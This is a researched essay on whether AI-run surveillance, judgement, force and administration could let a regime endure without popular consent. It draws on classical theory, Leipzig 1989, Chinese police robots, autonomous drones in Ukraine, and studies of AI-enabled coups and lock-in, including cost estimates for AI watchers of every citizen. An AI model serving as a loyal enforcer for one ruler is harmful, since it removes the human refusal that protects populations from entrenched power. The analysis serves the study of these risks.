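# Whether AI-enabled enforcement could make durable order independent of popular consent

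## Why has lasting rule been thought to need consent?

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police, informers, judges and clerks to enforce their will, and these people can refuse. Many political thinkers have concluded that no order lasts long unless the people under it, or a good part of them, accept it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that conclusion. If machines could detect, judge and punish disobedience with few or no people involved, which is known as automated enforcement, an order might survive for generations whether or not its subjects accepted it. Whether such an order could last is a separate question from whether it would be right.

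Popular consent means the acceptance of an order by most of those who live under it, shown by willing compliance and not only by fear. Legitimacy is a belief, held by the ruled or by those who enforce the rules, that the order has a right to their obedience. Cooperation is broader than either and covers all the work and obedience that rulers need from others, whether motivated by belief, pay, habit or fear. A tax clerk who despises the government but still processes the returns is cooperating without consenting. Durability is how long an order keeps its basic rules and its rulers. The relevant span here is several generations, since many hated governments have lasted a decade or two.

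### Belief, cooperation and the loyalty of enforcers

Arguments about consent often fail to distinguish what a population believes about its government, what it does for that government each day, and whether the enforcers (the soldiers, police, informers, officials and judges who carry out orders) stay loyal. These do not always go together. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years. His troops are so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even complains. The people detest him throughout, and they greet the old prince with joy when he returns with a foreign army. Until then, the usurper has his subjects' obedience and his troops' loyalty without popular approval.

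In *Watching the Watchers*, a study of the secret police in six communist states in Europe after 1945, Henry Thomson describes governments that doubted the loyalty of their own conscripts. When mass unrest broke out in East Germany in 1953 and in Hungary in 1956, the leaders turned to Soviet troops because they feared that their own would refuse to act. Polish leaders seriously considered the same step in 1980–81. These governments lacked popular belief in their rule and, in the worst crises, could not count on all of their own forces, so they survived by relying on enforcers from abroad. The six regimes lasted until 1989, more than forty years but still short of several generations.

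### The classical argument

Étienne de la Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in France around 1552, asked why whole nations suffer under one man who has only the power they give him. Part of his answer was custom, since people born into subjection think it normal. The rest was a chain of dependants. He argued that a tyrant is protected by five or six accomplices who share in the plunder, not by guards and weapons, and remarked that the Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved. Six hundred people profit under the six accomplices, and they in turn promote six thousand, who govern provinces and handle money. The chain continues down to a hundred thousand people and even millions.

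De la Boétie's figures are rhetorical, but the mechanism is clear enough. Each man serves the one above him for what he can take from those below. De la Boétie thought that favours could give a tyranny almost as many beneficiaries as liberty would have. His remedy was for the majority to stop serving, which does not quite fit his diagnosis, because if the chain of accomplices keeps the country subdued, their refusal matters more than the peasants' does.

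Two centuries later, Hume made the point more generally in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that because the governed are many and the governors few, force is always on the side of the governed, and only opinion supports the governors. Fear cannot be the original source of a ruler's power, because one man can physically overpower only a few people. To terrify a nation, he must already have others acting for him, and his hold over them rests on what they think or what they suppose everyone else thinks. Hume divided opinion into a sense of interest (this government is useful, and no other that could easily be set up would be better) and a sense of right, which applies to both power and property and usually grows with time.

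A despotism may need the favourable opinion of only a few thousand armed men. Hume allowed that a Roman emperor or a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he thought such a ruler had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion." He added that a government is very secure when the belief that it is advantageous prevails among people in general "or among those who have the force in their hands."

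The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this line of thought into a theory of resistance. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, listed six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning how far subjects accept the ruler's right to command
- human resources, the number and organisation of those who obey and assist
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
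- material resources, including property, money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments available for use against subjects and other rulers

Sharp argued that none of these sources of power belongs to the ruler by nature, and that each depends on people who can withhold it. This applies even to sanctions. Loyal police can punish everyone else, but something other than punishment has to keep the police loyal, and opponents can try to undermine it. Sharp also claimed that rulers need more helpers as their control becomes more extensive and detailed, which is the premise of his that automation most directly threatens.

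Gene Sharp did not think withdrawing cooperation was easy. People must refuse in large numbers, keep refusing under repression, and act through bodies that can organise them, such as churches, unions, villages or professions. Where a ruler has broken those bodies, he can deal with his subjects one at a time. Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, thought this account was still too simple. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), he argued that the division into rulers and subjects fits bureaucracies poorly, because nearly everyone in them has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who might walk out together are divided by skill, wages and ethnicity, and some of them benefit from the system that oppresses them. Martin thought technology mattered too. A community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer, and telephones help resisters more than television does. On this view, the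 power to withdraw cooperation varies with a society's technology and could shrink.

Hannah Arendt (1969) argued in *Reflections on Violence*, later expanded into the book *On Violence*, that even a violent state depends on people's cooperation. Even a totalitarian ruler, she wrote, needs a secret police and its informers. She distinguished power, which always requires many people acting together, from violence, which relies on instruments and can up to a point do without large numbers. Theorists had predicted since the start of the century that better weapons would make revolutions rarer, but the following seventy years were full of them. Arendt thought this was because states have always been so much better armed than their people that widening the gap makes hardly any difference. The state wins every contest of violence as long as its soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons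 change hands, which sometimes took only a few hours in Hungary in 1956.

Sharp and Arendt both use "consent" very broadly. Martin describes Sharp's consent as including passive acquiescence as well as active support, and Arendt called civil obedience the outward sign of "support and consent." In this sense, a conscript who fires on a crowd because his officer would otherwise shoot him has consented, and the claim that all rule needs consent becomes true almost by definition. If consent means willing acceptance by most of the population, these arguments show only that a ruler needs the cooperation of a fair number of people, some of them armed, and leave open what everyone else must think.

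### Conquest, terror and the passage of time

Historical evidence also counts against the stronger claim. In his essay on the original contract, Hume attacked the idea that governments rest on an agreement with the people. He wrote that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. The subjects of a new regime obey at first from fear and necessity, and the ruler has to watch for every sign of revolt. Over time, the people come to accept as their lawful princes a family they once saw as foreign conquerors, because they think long possession has given it a title. Hume still called consent the best foundation a government could have, but he thought it very rare.

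If he was right, the usual inference that consent makes regimes last has cause and effect backwards. Old regimes tend to be accepted, but they may be accepted because they are old, in which case their acceptance is little evidence of how they survived their early years. A regime that could hold on by force for long enough might gain consent later without having needed it.

Hume also noticed that enforcers may have little loyalty to the ruler they serve. A bold man at the head of an army or faction can rule a people who outnumber his supporters a hundred to one, provided he stops them from meeting and learning their own strength. Even the men who help him usurp power may wish him gone. They keep obeying because none of them knows what the others intend, and Hume called this ignorance the sole cause of the usurper's security. So the opinion that sustains a despot can be merely each guard's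 guess about what the other guards intend, even if none of them thinks well of him.

Arendt herself had doubts about how far refusal could go. She wrote that Gandhi's campaign succeeded against Britain but would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or pre-war Japan. The philosopher Richard Bernstein, in *Violence*, compares this with a case that Arendt admired. Under Nazi occupation, the Danes refused to help round up their Jewish neighbours, warned them to hide, and carried them to Sweden in fishing boats. Non-cooperation could therefore defeat a particular policy of even Hitler's government, though it did not end the occupation.

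She also pointed to slavery, the most despotic form of rule she knew of. Slaves outnumbered their masters, who had no great superiority in the means of coercion but were organised and showed solidarity with one another. Slave-holding societies in the ancient world maintained this rule for centuries, easily passing a test of several generations, without any real consent from the slaves.

Terror of Stalin's kind seems less stable, because its victims include the people who operate it. Thomson notes that Stalin twice purged the leadership of his own secret police. Arendt thought that Soviet officials relaxed the terror after his death because they could see it leading to the paralysis of the whole country. In her view they did not fear an uprising, since terror is a very good safeguard against one. This is her reading of one case, and she acknowledged other plausible explanations.

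Historically, then, durable rule has been linked directly to the cooperation of some people and indirectly to popular consent. Rulers recruit their enforcers from the population, so discontent among the public tends to spread to the enforcers too, and an unwilling population takes more enforcers to control.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany tested these ideas under unusually good conditions, because few states have watched their people so closely. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, employed 91,015 full-time staff by 1988 and ran 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the archive that holds its files, the BStU. In a country of about 16 million that is roughly one person in 57. The journalist John Koehler arrived at one in 66, or one in 166 for full-time officers alone, as Kirkus Reviews' *Stasi* reports in a notice of his 1999 book. He put the Gestapo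 at one agent for every 2,000 people. (For the Soviet KGB the review prints one in 5,830, but its own figures of 480,000 agents and 280 million people give one in 583.)

The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk counts only 109,000 informers, which would lower the ratio to about one in 80. The German government explained the gap in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013), a reply to questions from members of parliament. The higher total includes some 63,000 people who either helped to hide the Stasi's contacts, for example by lending rooms for secret meetings, or were openly loyal citizens who had agreed to assist it. It also includes about 15,000 informers of the foreign intelligence branch, some of whom the Stasi may already have counted. Informers were extraordinarily common on any of these figures. Most of them did not act under duress. A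 study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, reported by the German broadcaster DW, found that political ideals were their main motive, with money a minor one and blackmail rare.

In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig gathered in churches for Monday prayers and then demonstrated in the streets. *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("Police methods can no longer deal with this phenomenon"), by the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, gives the fullest short account of who gave which orders on 9 October. On 8 October Erich Honecker, who led the ruling party, the SED, told its regional secretaries to prevent any further disturbances from the outset. The same day Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, put his whole ministry on full alert and ordered his staff to carry their service weapons at all times. Gerhard Straßenburg, the Leipzig police chief, already had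 an approved plan to use about 8,000 police, Stasi troops, soldiers and factory militiamen to keep a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they would split it up, encircle the parts and arrest the leaders.

The authorities made sure people knew the risk. The local newspaper had printed a commissioned letter from a militia commander which, according to *9 October in Leipzig*, left no doubt that the forces were ready to use violence. But that afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur called three local party officials to his home, and by half past four, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, they had prepared a statement that promised dialogue and appealed for calm. Local radio broadcast it.

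More than 70,000 people began to march between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. At 6.35 Straßenburg obtained a decision from the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, that his men should protect themselves and leave the march alone. Immediately afterwards Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, ordered the forces to act only if somebody attacked them or public buildings. He had also telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed the station.

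Other accounts differ on Berlin's role in this. According to *October 9, 1989*, from Leipzig's Stasi museum in the Runde Ecke, the police chief suggested a retreat and the acting party secretary cancelled the operation on his own authority because nobody could reach Honecker by telephone. Hertle writes that the minister agreed to it. Both accounts say the initiative came from Leipzig, and Hertle's timing makes it unlikely that Krenz personally interceded to keep the peace, as his supporters later claimed.

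The enforcers did not mutiny, and Hertle records no refusal of an order to shoot, but he does record that the force was already disintegrating. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength. Five other militia companies mustered between 40 and 58 per cent of their men, and the rest had stayed at home or changed sides. Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the commanders' will to act. DW suggests that men who had prepared for a violent crowd may not have known how to respond to a peaceful one. By that autumn, outside help of the kind that came in 1953 was no longer available. IBTimes UK's *Berlin Wall* reports, from an adviser's diary, that after a later meeting with Krenz the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told his aides that keeping Soviet soldiers out of East Germany was an absolute priority.

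In Leipzig, the state had enough information and a detailed plan, but too few people willing to carry the plan out against so many of their neighbours and workmates. Three days before the demonstration, the police expected up to 50,000 people, which was low but not wildly so. This was only one evening in one city, and large crowds do not always win. Chinese troops had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square just four months earlier. But Leipzig shows that dense surveillance can leave a ruler as dependent on enforcers as before.

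### Arendt's exception

Arendt saw one way this dependence might end. She wrote in 1969 that no government had ever rested exclusively on the means of violence, and that only "the development of robot soldiers" could change that. Such machines would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She took the possibility from the engineer M. W. Thring, who had predicted in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. His date was badly wrong, but the exception follows from her own reasoning. Better weapons had never made revolutions rarer, she argued, because someone still had to obey the order to use them. Robot soldiers would remove that need for obedience. They would also undo Hume's premise that one man's force reaches only a short way.

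The exception is narrow because a push-button of this sort only lets its owner kill. Arendt held that a gun can produce instant obedience but never power, by which she meant people acting together.

Enforcement machines still depend on people to build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant is fully self-sufficient. Roger Berkowitz made this point about military drones in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College. But he thought that programmers and electricians would find it far easier to justify their jobs to themselves than soldiers and secret agents do, because they would not be the ones arresting and killing dissenters. He offered this as a judgement about human nature, without evidence from people who do such work. If he is right, automation would shorten de la Boétie's chain of dependants and also give the people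 left in it less reason to break it.

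## How could AI replace the people rulers depend on to enforce their will?

Arendt's robot soldiers would replace only one kind of enforcer. A ruler with an obedient army still needs someone to find out who is plotting, decide whom to punish, and keep taxes and permits moving, and all of those people can refuse too. Several recent writers have extended her exception to the whole apparatus of rule. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

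1. Rule depends on certain tasks, chiefly watching the population, identifying and judging the disobedient, using force against them, and administering the country.
2. Until now people have done these tasks, and people can refuse.
3. AI systems, and the machines they control, can do the tasks well enough and cheaply enough to take those people's place.
4. The owners of AI systems can build them so that they do not refuse.
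5. Therefore refusal no longer limits what a ruler can do or how long he can last.

The claim that people have done the work of enforcement and could refuse it restates the classical argument. Whether machines can do this work is partly a question about systems already on sale in 2026, but the claim that they can do all of it assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The claim that machines will not refuse is trivial for a simple drone, but for AGI it assumes successful alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or owners intend. The conclusion also rests on a separate assumption that the ruler needs nothing else from the population, such as food or taxes.

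A weaker form of the argument requires only partial automation. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people than a traditional one, so its commander has fewer officers to win over. Partial automation could therefore let rulers tighten control without the additional helpers that Gene Sharp thought they would need.

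### Watching

The Stasi needed a huge staff and even more informers to watch East Germany. Cameras and software now do much of this work. Tokson cites estimates that China has over half of the world's surveillance cameras, many of them linked to facial recognition that tracks where people go and whom they meet. The authorities have put such cameras inside residential buildings, hotels and karaoke bars.

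In Xinjiang, where the government persecutes the Uyghur minority, checkpoints match faces against photographs that police took at compulsory "health checks", and the system registers when a Uyghur reaches the edge of his neighbourhood. Some Uyghurs have to carry a phone app that alerts the police to Arabic script or verses of the Quran. American police use milder forms of surveillance. Chicago and New York have thousands or tens of thousands of cameras, with software that can pick out a car in a shop's car park after closing time, so nobody has to watch the footage.

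The equipment is cheap compared with a secret police force. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026), a report from a police technology fair in Jiangsu, cites China Daily figures showing that China's spending on public security IT rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 spending comes to about 18 yuan per inhabitant, or less than three US dollars, excluding the wages of the police who use the equipment.

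People still install and repair these systems and, most importantly, act on what the systems find. Cameras also miss some of what informers supplied. An informer at dinner could hear that someone had lost faith in the party and report it, while a state without microphones in every home has to infer such things from messages and movements. Machines have taken over more of the watching than of any other task, but watching alone may achieve little, as in Leipzig.

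### Identifying and judging

Stasi officers had to read informers' reports and decide who was a threat, and courts might then have to convict those people. Facial recognition now does part of the identifying by matching faces in a crowd to names. American police have arrested people based on these matches, some of them wrongly, as Tokson notes. According to *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from a Georgetown University review, the authorities have used tools such as Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify to identify and punish protesters, and data platforms such as Palantir's can combine government and commercial records on a target.

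Machines that judge conduct deal mostly with small offences so far. Since May 2026, the Chinese city of Hangzhou has used 15 wheeled traffic robots with cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red. Their maker, SUPCON, told Reuters that they recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy and had issued over 170,000 warnings by August. The company also says they have cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 per cent. Reuters could not confirm the figures (*China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, AsiaOne, 2026). The robots only warn people, and human officers still handle enforcement (Popa, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026).

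Even so, automatic detection of petty offences could serve a political purpose. Tokson argues that pervasive surveillance might give the police grounds to arrest almost anyone for offences such as speeding or jaywalking. A ruler could then give the police a list of opponents to arrest on evidence already on file, and would have little need for a machine that can recognise disloyalty.

Rulers still need judges to sentence people, and a judge may refuse to jail a dissident for jaywalking. To replace judges, an AI would have to weigh evidence and apply the law to unfamiliar cases, and the police would have to treat its verdicts as binding.

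### Using force

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed back the soldiers, who did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked if he wasn't ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Tokson, who tells the story, remarks that shame would not stop a machine.

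Police can already buy robots that use some force without waiting for a human decision. At the Jiangsu fair, Tay photographed a four-legged robot firing a net over a person posing as an attacker. Its maker, Nexwise, has trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including a raised knife, and has sold such devices to 30 Chinese cities. Other Chinese police robots knock suspects over or follow a wanted person until officers arrive.

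Most police robots do less than this. The Hangzhou traffic robots carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone. SUPCON had nearly 50 of them working in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. At the Hangzhou marathon in November, humanoid robots from another company patrolled preset routes and gave warnings. Zhang (2026) writes in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that their purpose was to ease the workload of frontline officers.

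Automation has gone much further in the war in Ukraine. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first time such machines had killed people. AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area that operators select.

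An autonomous weapon also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, apparently describes the same attack and reports that the drone ran on a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers. This kind of autonomy evidently does not require exotic hardware.

Ukraine also uses ground robots widely, but mostly for tasks other than combat. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that they had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions in 2026 by 20 August. In July an unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets with no soldier ashore. But in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks involve combat, and about 95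 per cent are supply runs or evacuations. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labour. Mines, drones, gunfire and lost radio links often destroy them.

Attempts to do without soldiers have had mixed results. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the robots' assault, but he thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which robots break through enemy lines before infantry follow. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that another robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route troops had scanned beforehand, which freed its crew to watch for mines and Russian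 drones.

For a ruler worried about the loyalty of his own forces, automating supply runs may matter as much as automating the guns, since a truck driver can desert as easily as a rifleman. Machines are weakest at ordinary repression. Kokhanovskyy's drones come close to Arendt's push-button because they kill whatever is in the chosen area. To break up a march as the Leipzig police had planned, machines would have to pick out leaders among tens of thousands of people whose labour the state will need the next morning. Catching one man with a knife in a net is a much simpler task. As of late 2026, people still make the arrests, guard the prisoners, hold the ground, and load and repair the machines.

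### Administering

Officials rarely mutiny, but they do lose files, apply rules leniently or warn people in advance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) count this discretion as a real check on power, along with officials' ability to refuse or expose orders they think illegitimate, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. A head of state who replaced officials with loyal AI systems would remove that check. The change would be most serious in bodies that exist to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have legal powers that they leave unused for lack of staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, for instance by enforcing neglected rules only against opponents.

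Automating office work doesn't require robots, and language models can already draft letters, sort applications and check returns. A government can automate this work gradually in the name of efficiency, without announcing any political purpose. People still hold the legal authority to sign, and they decide how to interpret rules that conflict.

Faster administration does not always strengthen the centre, either. Bidochko reports that Ukrainian officers described ground robots cutting paperwork and a shared live picture that lets an officer coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval to pass through the hierarchy. This gives junior officers more discretion, whereas a ruler who feared defection (enforcers refusing orders, standing aside or changing sides) would want them to have less discretion.

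### A workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace all of these people with systems loyal to a single person. This would end a dependence that now spreads power through society, even under dictators. Human loyalty takes constant effort to earn and keep, whereas developers could train an AI workforce to be loyal from the start. A successful plotter could later replace even the allies who had helped him, and strikes might no longer trouble him.

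They do not expect this to happen by default. They foresee pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But a head of state who is already commander-in-chief has a plausible case for insisting that military robots obey him. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do when the law and his orders conflict, or when different authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war or a pandemic, governments might rush systems into service before anyone had settled these questions.

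They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working day and night. In April 2025 they said explicitly that their scenarios required AI much more capable than any that existed then. Models have improved a great deal since, particularly at work done on a computer, but robots have further to go.

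In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that human helpers matter because soldiers belong to the society they control. In Ghana, a military government faced widespread discontent and handed power back to a more democratic one, because the country could not function well without the cooperation of other groups. Sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those groups.

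He also drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest to shape what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers who dislike a government keep defending it while they expect their comrades to, and plotters win by persuading each soldier that the others have already changed sides, often by capturing a radio station. The same kind of uncertainty protected Hume's usurper. Machines under a single command do not watch one another for signs of wavering, so neither a plotter nor a crowd could start the kind of collapse that was thinning out the militia companies in Leipzig.

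Partial automation might be enough to seize power. Davidson thinks a tenth of a force could carry out a coup if the other nine-tenths did nothing in the confusion. Holding power for generations is harder, because the remaining soldiers would have years to find out what their comrades really thought.

Tokson's remark about shame leaves out the possibility that machines could be built to refuse orders. Developers already train AI systems to refuse some requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Such a rule would deliberately preserve soldiers' power to refuse, but it would last only as long as someone could stop the ruler from repealing it.

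### Rebellion without defectors

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) extend the argument from seizing power to keeping it. Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. They ask why past governments failed to achieve it, and divide successful internal rebellions into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, rebel or allow a rebellion they could have stopped. In the second, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters oppose them throughout.

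Automation could protect a regime from both defection and rebellion. If AGI systems aligned with the regime's goals ran all its critical functions, there would be no essential supporters left to defect. If the gap in power between the regime and its population were large enough, a rebellion against loyal forces would have no chance. The demonstrators in Leipzig could not have won a battle and relied on the state's forces standing aside.

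Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop this argument more fully by describing a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI agents, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. Because those agents would provide every essential service, the rest of the population could not significantly harm the institution just by refusing to cooperate and would have to act against it.

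Replacing the people a ruler depends on with machines would undermine the classical theory of resistance. Strikes, boycotts, desertion and tax refusal work by withholding something the ruler needs. If machines supplied the labour, skills, transport and punishments on Sharp's list, a general strike would leave the strikers hungry without harming the ruler.

Refusing to work also has practical advantages that people would lose if AI replaced them. No prison can hold an entire workforce, and someone who stays at home needs no weapons or secret meetings. Sabotage and armed revolt take preparation, which leaves traces. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a serious attempt to destabilise the institution to require many steps with obvious potential for danger, each of which an AI monitoring system might detect.

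They suspect that the institution would need fairly little surveillance. It would have to control access to powerful weapons and stop people from leaving its reach, which over the very long timescale they consider means settling elsewhere in space. It might also have to suppress a few ideas, such as arguments that could destabilize the AI systems. Otherwise, they think censorship would be largely unnecessary, because the government would no longer depend on the people and could survive even if everyone openly despised it.

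The claim is about what is feasible, and they say little about how likely it is. They also assume nearly worldwide dominance, which a government with strong foreign rivals would not have. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive. They add that preventing revolution need not make the population powerless, because the founders could let people change the system by voting.

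### The cost of a watcher for everyone

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider an extreme case, which they think goes well beyond what stability requires, in which one AI system constantly watches each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. Together these perform between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second, which is probably similar to or greater than the human brain. Suppose that this much hardware could run one watcher as capable as a person. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so for a country of 80 million people the annual bill would be:

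80,000,000 × 8,760 × $10 ≈ $7 trillion

That is more than Germany, a country of roughly this size, produces in a year. The world also had only enough chips to run a few million such systems. Human watchers would be even less practical. Watching one person around the clock takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks, so the country would need about 336 million watchers.

Historically, the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, computation that cost $10 in 2022 would cost somewhere between $1 and $5 by late 2026, although rental prices also depend on the demand for chips. The price would reach a hundredth of its 2022 level around 2030 on the fast trend and in the late 2040s on the slow one. As the table shows, a country could save just as much by watching only the one person in a hundred whom its software has flagged.

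| Hourly price of one watcher | Yearly cost, all 80 million people | Yearly cost, 1 person in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (2022 price) | $7 trillion | $70 billion |
| $5 (late 2026, slow trend) | $3.5 trillion | $35 billion |
| $1 (late 2026, fast trend) | $700 billion | $7 billion |
| $0.10 (hundredfold fall) | $70 billion | $700 million |

On the trend estimates for 2026, watching everyone closely would still be ruinously expensive, since even $700 billion is around a seventh of Germany's output. If software could do the job, a large state could already afford to watch closely only the 1 per cent of people who are flagged. Existing surveillance works this way, with simple programs scanning everybody and officers looking at what the programs pick out. The main difficulty would then be accuracy rather than cost, because nobody would be closely watching the other 99 per cent.

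These sums cover only surveillance, and physically acting on what it finds would require robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. One robot for every hundred inhabitants, working around the clock, would cost the same country about $126 billion a year at $18 an hour and $7 billion at $1. This assumes the robots could do a police officer's job, which those on sale in 2026 cannot do.

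### Where the argument is most exposed

If all the premises hold, lasting rule requires neither popular consent nor the cooperation of human enforcers. Ruling without human enforcers is the more radical result, because even Hume's despot depended on his guards. Even if the premises hold, such an order might never be built, and it might not survive an attack from abroad.

Machines are becoming able to do the work of enforcement, fastest in surveillance and slowest in physical policing. Even partial automation would matter, because a ruler whose machines did nine-tenths of the work would still need people for the rest, but he would need fewer and could choose them more carefully.

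A more important premise is that the machines will not refuse orders. Soldiers waver at different times and for different reasons, but copies of one AI system share its flaws, so if one copy disobeyed an order, all of them might do so at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution as solid, but they are somewhat less certain that AI systems can acquire the intended goals and keep them.

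Obedience is also harder to guarantee in more capable systems. A drone that kills everything in a field cannot refuse orders, but it also cannot run a ministry. A system that could administer a province, recognise a new kind of plot and judge unforeseen cases would need some understanding of the purpose of its orders. Its obedience would then depend on how well its makers had aligned it, and on whether that alignment lasted for generations.

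## Would rulers still need the population's work and taxes?

A ruler whose machines obeyed every order would still need food, electricity, spare parts and money, which police cannot produce. As long as other people produce them, those people can strike, work badly, hide their income or leave the country, and a government that depends on them may have to offer something in return.

Rulers who depend on people's work don't necessarily treat them well. Slave-holders needed their slaves' labour and took it by force, and automated surveillance could make forced labour easier to supervise. Force works less well where a ruler needs effort or judgement that a supervisor cannot easily check. In Ticchi and Vindigni's (2008) theory of political change, a mass army fights well only if its conscripts try hard, so a ruling oligarchy may promise them a share of the country's income. Kulveit, Douglas and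 colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

### What workers, taxpayers and soldiers have won

The statistical evidence that strikes won people the vote is weak. A 2007 study by Kim linked strikes to voting reform in 12 Western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War. Aidt and Jensen (2014) report in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that the correlation does not hold after allowing for lasting differences between countries, or for shocks that hit all of them at once.

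Aidt and Jensen found better evidence that elites shared power because they feared revolution. They measured that fear by counting revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe between 1820 and 1938, since an uprising abroad could alarm a government and encourage its opponents. One extra event was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries and 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform. An unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern, but they calculated that its influence would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times that of the factors they controlled for.

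Their model also indicates what cheaper repression would do. An elite that expects a revolution prefers extending the vote to repression if

σ > (y_A − y_D) / (1 − β)

Here σ is what repression costs each member of the elite, y_A and y_D are what each member receives per period under autocracy and democracy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. If democracy would cost each member 1 unit a year and β is 0.9, the total loss is worth 10 units, so the elite will reform only if repression costs more than that. Automated police would lower σ and could block reform even in an economy that still needed every worker. However, the model does not include strikes. Workers would still have some bargaining power because a long strike would reduce y_A, as the elite receive less under autocracy when nobody is working.

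Tax bargaining is the idea that people who pay for a government demand a say in it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes one of the few field experiments on the subject, which Paler conducted with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A "taxation" treatment made villagers monitor their officials more closely, and a "windfall" treatment did not. McGuirk's analysis of surveys from 15 African countries found that where income from natural resources rose, people noticed less tax enforcement and wanted democracy less. Both studies concern what citizens demand, and neither shows that governments give in to those demands.

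The link between mass armies and the vote has firmer support, but only for conscription in wartime. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined countries since the Napoleonic Wars that had not yet given all men the vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the male vote in a given year was about 1.5 per cent. With conscription, it was 11.9 per cent in wartime and 2.3 per cent in peacetime, and the peacetime figure is statistically indistinguishable from the rate without conscription. The wartime figure rests on few cases, as the data contain only 47 extensions in all.

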